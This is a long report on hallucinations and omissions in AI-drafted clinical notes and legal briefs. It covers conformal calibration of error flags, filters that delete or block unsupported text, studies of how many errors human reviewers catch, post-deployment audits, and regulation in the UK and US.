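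CARE's guarantee also covers only errors that GPT-5 labelled, and GPT-5 missed about half of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians identified in the conversation summaries. CARE still flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians called hallucinated across 46 documents, because its thresholds are cautious enough to catch many errors that GPT-5 overlooked. Results were worse for the 15 conversation summaries. CARE missed a hallucination in three of them (20%) by one clinician's labels and four (27%) by the other's, compared with one by GPT-5's. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate, and they don't show that the 15% limit holds for errors as clinicians define them.

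Errors that both the labelling model and the judge miss are the most damaging, because they don't appear as failures in the calibration data. In a simulation of such shared errors, the failure rate rose to 16–17% for conversations and for hospital stays summarized from one note, and to 27% for stays summarized from all their notes. Labels from clinicians avoid this problem but cost far more. The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study took two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one person would need about 110 hours to label 99 notes of 27 sentences each, whereas preparing 100 conversations with CARE's models cost about $6.

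The guarantee also treats all errors alike, so a missed allergy makes a summary a failure just as a missed line about a nurse's visit does. Bedi and colleagues note that the method can weight errors by harm, but they had no clinically validated weights. A clinic could instead define a failure as a missed major hallucination and set a lower target for it. If 17% of its notes contain a major hallucination, a 5% target with 99 calibration notes would allow at most four failures, so the system would have to flag most of the major errors.

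Bedi and colleagues chose 15% as a moderate example, not as a clinical recommendation. For a clinic that writes 1,000 notes a week, a 15% target permits an average of 150 notes a week with an unflagged hallucination. They suggest a lower target where missed content would do more harm, as in a discharge medication plan, and a higher one where a later reader will still check the source.

### Deleting claims and the problem of empty answers

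Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a similar method in 2024 that deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them. For each calibration answer, a program finds the lowest cutoff at which every remaining claim is true. With 99 calibration answers and a target error rate of 10%, the method uses the 90th smallest of these cutoffs. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim after filtering, provided it comes from the same mix as the calibration answers. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false.

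*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on biographies, math problems and search questions. The models always had suitable reference text, so bad retrieval could not have caused the errors. At strict targets, the filters removed many true claims and often left answers that were empty or too vague to be useful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are not empty after filtering, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

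Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show that a strict target can remove most claims. They tested systems that search several times, using each search's results to plan the next. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, up from 56% to 76% without the filter. But only 4% to 31% of claims survived, and only 10% to 51% of answers had any claims left.

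The success rate is much lower when empty answers are excluded. In the test with the most empty answers, 9.7% of answers still had text, and at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. Only answers with text can contain such a claim, so at least 29% of the answers a user could read were not fully supported. The filter deleted so much partly because the calibration sets were small. With 30 examples and a 95% target, it could not allow a single failure in calibration.

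### When the data or the model changes

The guarantee holds only if new drafts resemble the calibration set. To test this, Chen and colleagues calibrated filters for a small open model on claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on math problems. Calibrating on the small model's own claims worked better. So, as with judge models, changing the drafting model requires new labels.

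In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The filters let many of these through, and the success rate dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the success rate but produced many more empty answers, because the scores could not separate false claims from true ones. Adding too few left the rate below the target, and a hospital can't know in advance how many such errors to expect.

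*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found, in tests of eight small models, that changing only a model's sampling temperature or numerical precision can invalidate the calibration. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor for notice of such changes and recalibrate after them.

Several newer methods try to keep more of the text or to protect particular groups. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine the scores of three models and set a separate threshold for each group of questions. Their filter sorts claims from most to least likely to be true, multiplies the probabilities in that order, and keeps claims until the running product falls below a cutoff. If four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73,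 so a cutoff of 0.9 keeps the first three. On medical questions with a 90% target, this method kept 50% of claims, while two earlier filters kept 2% and 31%.

Separate thresholds also reduce differences between groups. With one threshold for all medical questions and a target of 80%, only 73% of answers in the riskiest group were free of false claims after filtering. With separate thresholds, 80% were. But each group needs its own labelled examples, which may be hard to collect for rare conditions.

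Noh and colleagues also calibrated on easy questions and tested on hard ones. At the 80% target, the success rates in the three risk groups fell to between 65% and 77%. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones raised the rates to between 75% and 84%, but two of the three groups still missed the target.

Prinster and colleagues limit the share of remaining claims that are false, instead of treating one false claim as a complete failure. This makes calibration harder because deleting more text can increase that share. If an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, deleting five true claims raises the false share from 20% to 40%. Their method starts from the safest threshold and loosens it until the estimated risk exceeds the target. On medical questions, it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives and often many more. But a 5% limit would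 allow two false claims in a note with 40 claims, so this approach suits background information better than a medication list.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes generating text that meets the target from the start, which gave more useful results than deleting claims afterwards. The benefit was greatest when claims depended on each other. For example, deleting "The patient takes warfarin" makes "The dose is 5 mg" meaningless or misleading.

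Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, avoid invented statements by building summaries from sentences copied from the source. With 100 calibration documents, they set a threshold that keeps a chosen share of the important sentences with a chosen probability. Doctors and administrators could each label what matters to them and get different thresholds. If a language model then rewrites the extract for smoothness, the guarantee no longer applies.

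### Flag, delete or block

A false alarm costs something different for each action, so the thresholds should differ too. Flagging a correct sentence wastes 30 seconds of a doctor's time, which gave the 1% threshold. Deleting a correct sentence creates an omission. If losing a true sentence does $m_o$ of harm and keeping a false one does $m_h$, deletion is better than leaving the sentence unmarked when

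$$p\,m_h > (1-p)\,m_o, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{m_o}{m_o+m_h}.$$

If a false sentence is three times as harmful as a missing true one, deleting a sentence is better than leaving it in unchecked when its probability of being false is above 25%. For most sentences above that threshold, flagging would still be better than deleting, because a reviewer can spend 30 seconds checking each one, then remove the false ones and keep the true ones.

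Blocking withholds the whole draft, so one doubtful sentence can keep the doctor from seeing the rest. Bedi and colleagues calibrated two blocking rules to the same 15% target as CARE. One rejected a summary if its least supported sentence scored too low, and the other if its average score was too low. They rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, depending on the task. The highest rate came from the stricter rule for conversations, while CARE flagged 14% of sentences and kept every draft.

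| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Result in tests | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A short check | CARE flagged 8–24% of sentences in Llama's summaries at a 15% target | Drugs, doses, diagnoses, descriptions of cases |
| Delete | A true statement is lost | Rehman and Yeh's filters kept 4–31% of claims at a 95% target | Unsupported routine text that nobody will miss |
| Block | The whole draft is lost | CARE's comparison rules rejected 28–84% of summaries at a 15% target | Drafts with a missing or mismatched source |

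The tests in the table used different texts and targets, so they show the methods' drawbacks but can't be used to rank them. Flagging is the best default for documents that a professional will read anyway. But it does nothing if nobody reads the flags, so it is a poor choice for text that goes straight to a patient or client.

A system can also combine flagging and blocking. It could flag sentences at a low threshold but prevent the doctor from signing until they have resolved certain flags, such as a dose that conflicts with the record. The draft stays available in the meantime. Blocking the signature works best for checks with few false alarms.

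### Calibration for legal drafting

No published legal drafting workflow appears to have a threshold calibrated this way. Kuwahara and colleagues name law as a possible use, but none of their test sets covers law. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites related work on models that predict case outcomes and can abstain when their confidence is low. Predicting an outcome is a different task from checking whether a brief describes a case correctly.

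A firm could apply the same method to briefs by defining a failure as a brief with at least one unsupported citation that the system did not flag. This standard is hard to meet for long briefs. In Verma's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro with stricter instructions caught 89% of wrong page citations. If every brief had two such errors and a model caught each one independently at that rate, it would miss at least one in about 20% of briefs. Meeting a 15% target would require more flags.

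Labelling would also take a long time. If a lawyer needs six minutes to check a citation, checking 99 briefs with 40 citations each would take almost 400 hours. Checking one random citation from each brief would take about ten hours, but the target would then apply to citations instead of briefs. A 1% failure rate per citation could still leave an unflagged error in about a third of 40-citation briefs.

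A risk threshold has a more limited role in law because lawyers have to check every citation they file, even those with low risk scores. A firm can use the scores to decide which citations a senior lawyer reads first or which ones need a second reader. It can also block filing until someone has found every cited case. The system should let a lawyer clear that block by supplying the court's decision, because free databases lack some real cases.

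## Human review and monitoring in use

A flag reduces risk only if the reviewer acts on it. Hospitals and law firms rely on reviewers to remove the errors that remain in a draft, but few studies have counted how many errors reviewers catch.

### CARE's reader study

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE's flags with three clinicians, all co-authors of the study. Each clinician reviewed 25 summaries of doctor-patient conversations or hospital stays, highlighted important source content that the summary omitted, and edited the summary. The clinicians saw CARE's flags in 37 randomly chosen reviews out of the 75.

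| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Hallucinated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, and by its labels, editing had cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags therefore brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention without taking them more time, but there is no sign that the finished summaries were more complete.

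The result for hallucinations is even weaker. When the flags were on, clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that CARE had flagged and 58% of those it had not, so the flags can't explain the rise in editing from 47% to 56%. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change many sentences whether or not they were flagged. The study had three readers and used an earlier version of CARE, so it can't show that flags don't work. But clinicians left 49% of the flagged hallucinations unedited, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a flagged error will be corrected.

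### How many planted errors reviewers catch

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant errors in drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to fix it adequately. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited (epocrates), yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Only one doctor sent no faulty reply (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). This is roughly what we would expect if doctors caught each error a third of the time, because the chance of catching all four would be about 1%.

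These doctors were answering simulated messages from patients they had never met. A doctor who was in the room when the knee-pain patient described her medications has a better chance of noticing the amlodipine. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment contained an error. Major errors are rarer in real use, so people probably look for them less carefully.

Experience only partly protects against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3%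 to 45.5%. Reading an image differs from checking a sentence against a transcript, where anyone can look up the right answer.

Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate affect whether they check the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested reviewers who could check a client's briefs against source figures, with a true error rate of 30%. When told the true rate, reviewers made at least one lookup in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. They seem to have been language models following a prompt, so the percentages don't carry over to doctors or lawyers. But people could plausibly respond in the same way, so a vendor's claim of very low error rates could make reviewers less careful.

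No published experiment appears to have planted errors in AI-drafted briefs and counted how many practicing lawyers catch. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, which shows that lawyers' checks often fail but not how often they succeed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial measure because it examined the finished work of the 127 law students in its trial. Assignments completed with o1-preview still contained 11 hallucinations, a figure that vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes. That count doesn't show how many the students had already removed.

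Warnings have limited effect. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The warned students checked the summaries significantly more often, but not the math. Some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Users can also start out careful and come to trust the polished text, which a University of Wollongong study reported in LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* calls "verification drift."

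Even a careful reviewer has limited time. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, summarizes simulations in which clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. That is less than a third of the time needed to check every sentence of a typical note.

*For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers may find an invented drug harder to catch than a misheard word, because it may not make the sentence look wrong, as a misheard word often does. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

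### How much risk remains after review

Suppose a drafting model makes $m$ major errors per note. The verifier flags a share $f$ of them, and the reviewer corrects a share $a$ of the flagged errors and a share $b$ of the unflagged ones. The number left in the signed note is

$$m\,\bigl[f(1-a)+(1-f)(1-b)\bigr].$$

In a hypothetical clinic, draft notes contain an average of 0.2 major errors each. A verifier flags 90% of these errors, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the flagged errors and 30% of the unflagged ones. Of the 0.18 flagged errors per note, 0.036 remain uncorrected, as do 0.014 of the 0.02 unflagged errors. This leaves 0.05 major errors per note, a 75% reduction. If the clinic writes 1,000 notes a week, its signed notes would still contain about 50 major errors each week.

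The reviewer acts on four out of five flags, but the ignored flags account for 72% of the errors that remain after review. In the table, only one value changes at a time.

| Change | Flagged errors left per note | Unflagged errors left per note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| Verifier flags 95% | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| Reviewer corrects 90% of flagged errors | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
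| Reviewer stops checking unflagged text | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Verifier flags only 50% | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

With a good verifier, getting reviewers to act on more flags helps much more than flagging more errors. The obvious ways to do that are to show the conflicting transcript line beside each flag and to raise fewer false alarms. With a poor verifier, most of the remaining errors were never flagged, so the doctor's own reading matters more. A verifier may realistically catch only half of the errors, as GPT-5 did when labeling CARE's conversation summaries.

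The assumption that reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors may also be optimistic. If reviewers corrected flagged and unflagged errors at the same rates as clinicians edited them in CARE's study, about 0.10 major errors per note would remain, twice as many as under the 80% assumption. This estimate could still be too low because it counts every edit as a correction.

Errors that remain can also spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* inserted AI-generated content into hospital records and found that unsupported possible diagnoses passed into later model-written summaries, where standard metrics didn't detect them. The inserted content was synthetic, and the study didn't follow errors through several rounds of copying, so it doesn't show how fast they would accumulate in a real record.

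### Studies from working deployments

A general hospital in Kyoto used a commercial service to draft discharge summaries for its rehabilitation patients, and required the responsible therapist to check every draft. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, compared 11 of these drafts with the patients' records. They found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission. Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error (the 95% interval for this proportion is about 52% to 95%). Fabrications were the most serious kind, since five of the six were major.

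The median time to complete a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, including the therapist's checks and corrections. The therapists timed themselves, and the study covered only 38 summaries in total. Nakano and Imura found plenty to fix in the drafts, but they didn't evaluate the corrected versions, so the study doesn't show how much the therapists fixed. One feature worth copying is that, for past illnesses and other conditions, the system listed candidates and the therapist selected the right ones, so an invented diagnosis couldn't enter the summary just because nobody deleted it.

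In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten resident physicians at NYU Langone Health in New York edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary written by a physician and one by a model, and the residents didn't know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors then judged the edited model summaries more complete, but found more confabulations (invented content) in them, by about one point on a ten-point scale. The three-minute limit is artificial. The admissions date from December 2023, so newer models might do better.

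Ratings from live use give lower error rates than audits do. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in mid-2024 and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Because the physicians were rating their own notes, these figures cover only the errors they noticed. If they noticed hallucinations in a third of the affected notes, the true share would be about 35%.

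Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes instead of relying on the doctors who used the products. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, most often involving allergies, medications or invented patient details. Two products wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. A later reader, unlike the doctor on the call, would not know that no examination took place.

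*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of existing patient records. The physicians were mostly positive, and they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucinated summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate", an error that could alter treatment.

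### Error rates in documents written by people

Error rates in AI drafts should be compared with those in human drafts rather than with zero, because people also write things that never happened. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The vendor measured hallucination with a single yes-or-no question, and a strict enough definition would find some in almost anyone's notes. Small and colleagues also found fewer confabulations in physicians' text than in AI text.

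Reddy and colleagues compared the overall quality of notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote on five standard primary care cases. The 30 raters scored the human notes higher, HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports. The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). These scores don't give a hallucination rate. The AI researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner, in an interview on The Hospitalist's website, that scribes also miss whatever the clinician notices but doesn't say aloud, such as an examination finding.

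The gap is smaller in radiology. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which raters identified false findings in 11.3% of assessments of AI reports and 9.7% of assessments of radiologists' reports. They identified missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. But an X-ray report depends on interpreting an image, so these rates are weak evidence of how faithfully a model summarizes a conversation.

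The useful comparison for a hospital is between notes that doctors write alone and AI drafts that doctors have reviewed and signed. Review may make a raw draft better than a doctor's note even if it started out worse, but a slight initial advantage may reverse if doctors stop checking. Small and colleagues came closest to this comparison because residents edited both versions.

### Monitoring after adoption

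Auditing a random sample of notes is the best way to learn whether the risk is changing. The auditor needs the source, the draft, the flags and the signed version of each note. For every major error in the draft, the auditor records whether the verifier flagged it and whether it survived review. The hospital can use these records to estimate its own values for the residual-risk formula, but precise estimates require many notes. An audit of 100 drafts averaging 0.2 major errors each would find about 18 flagged errors, and if reviewers had corrected 14 of them, the 95% interval for their correction rate would run from 55% to 91%.

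Small audits also detect changes slowly. Suppose signed notes average 0.05 major errors each, and a hospital audits 60 notes a month, finding about three errors. To limit false alarms to about one month in 30, it would investigate only when it found seven or more. If the error rate doubled, the audit would find that many in only 39% of months. Auditing 240 notes a month and investigating at 19 errors would raise the monthly chance of detecting the doubling to about 87%. These figures assume that errors are independent and auditors catch all of them.

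The audit form could follow the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*. For each AI-written discharge document, the treating physician records errors in seven fixed categories, with hallucinations, omissions and contradictions listed separately. An independent auditor should check some of the documents in the same way, since the treating physician may have missed errors when first reading them.

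Hospitals can also plant errors in practice drafts to test reviewers, as long as those drafts never enter a patient's record. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, because they may be easier to spot than a model's own errors.

The percentage of text that doctors change is a weak signal of draft quality, though it is easy to collect and vendors often report it. A fall in edits could mean better drafts or less careful reviewers, and the New York residents edited the model's drafts less while leaving more invented content in them. Many edits also concern style. Usage logs are ambiguous too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, but this figure doesn't show whether the unused drafts were wrong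 or just unwanted. It would be more informative to log how often doctors change a drug or dose, and whether they accept, correct or dismiss each flag.

Incident reports can reveal serious errors that a small audit would miss, and patients may be the first to notice them. But like the list of court cases, the reports include only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so they can't show how often errors occur. A rise in reports after staff training may be a good sign, since it could mean that staff are catching more errors.

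Privacy rules can conflict with auditing. Tortus has a strict policy of not storing patient notes or transcripts. This protects patients' privacy, but if a doctor questions a line in a note weeks later, nobody can compare it with the conversation. A hospital could keep the transcripts of a small random sample of consultations, with patients' consent, and delete them after the audit.

After a change of model, note template or specialty, the hospital needs a new labelled sample before it relies on the old threshold. The old threshold may still work. When Bedi and colleagues applied CARE's omission thresholds from one task to another, the miss rate stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 combinations. But those thresholds were cautious to begin with and often flagged more text than necessary, and the result was not guaranteed. Before patients' records rely on a version made for a new template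 or specialty, the hospital could run it and the old version on the same consultations to see whether errors increase.

### What regulators and health systems require

Official guidance mostly makes the clinician responsible for checking AI output. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, found that they agree most clearly on the need for verification. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells practitioners to "thoroughly review and verify" AI-generated documentation before signing. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care holds the clinician responsible for the accuracy of the summary, and Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to verify AI-generated content before it enters the record. *Regulating the drafting fiction* argues that this safeguard is unstable because models change and clinicians over-rely on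 them, which fits the experiments with planted errors.

In guidance of April 2025, NHS England asks organizations that adopt an AI scribe to assess its clinical safety and data protection risks, and to check that the supplier meets the standard DCB0129. It treats tools that generate summaries as likely medical devices. Practice seems to have lagged behind this guidance. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. The patients' watchdog Healthwatch England had found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

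The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has since published guidance on when voice-based products count as medical devices, according to GMJ News' *UK Regulator Clarifies Classification Rules for Voice-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In September 2026 it also published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a set of recommendations for a future framework. Ministers backed all of the recommendations in October, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but vendors are not yet required to follow them. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* offers NHS organizations help buying and evaluating scribes, and acknowledges that their effect on safety is not yet well understood.

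In the United States, many scribes reach clinics without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because a 2016 law excludes administrative software and some record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device. A scribe that also suggested diagnoses could fall outside that exclusion. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

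None of these bodies appears to set a numerical limit on hallucination.

### Whether to set a numerical limit

One argument for a limit is that the present safeguard is weak. If doctors miss most planted errors, telling them to verify everything makes them responsible without removing much of the risk. A limit would give vendors a target, let small clinics buy a tool without running their own trial, and give hospitals a clear reason to suspend a tool that exceeds it. Other parts of medicine already have such limits. US rules for clinical laboratories, for example, set numerical limits on acceptable error in proficiency tests.

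The main objection to limits on error rates is that there is no agreed way to count errors. Fox and colleagues kept the notes, the model and the evidence the same and changed only the reviewing instruction, and the share of suspected errors that the model upheld went from 9.3% to 79.0%. They also cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2%. With a 10% limit, the product would fail under the automated review and pass under the clinicians' review. Laboratories can set limits because a blood sample has a reference value, but a clinical note has no equally firm standard.

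A limit could also do harm. If it covered only hallucinations, a vendor could meet it by making its tool write less. If it combined all errors into one figure, it would ignore their severity. And doctors who learn that a tool is certified as 97% accurate may check its output less, as the reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* did.

There are strong objections to setting a single national limit on hallucination rates now, but they don't rule out every limit. A regulator could first publish a counting method, with a fixed set of consultations, written rules and independent reviewers, and then set separate limits for major hallucinations and major omissions. A hospital can act sooner by setting its own labelling rules and deciding in advance to suspend a template if, for example, an audit of 240 signed notes finds 19 or more major errors.
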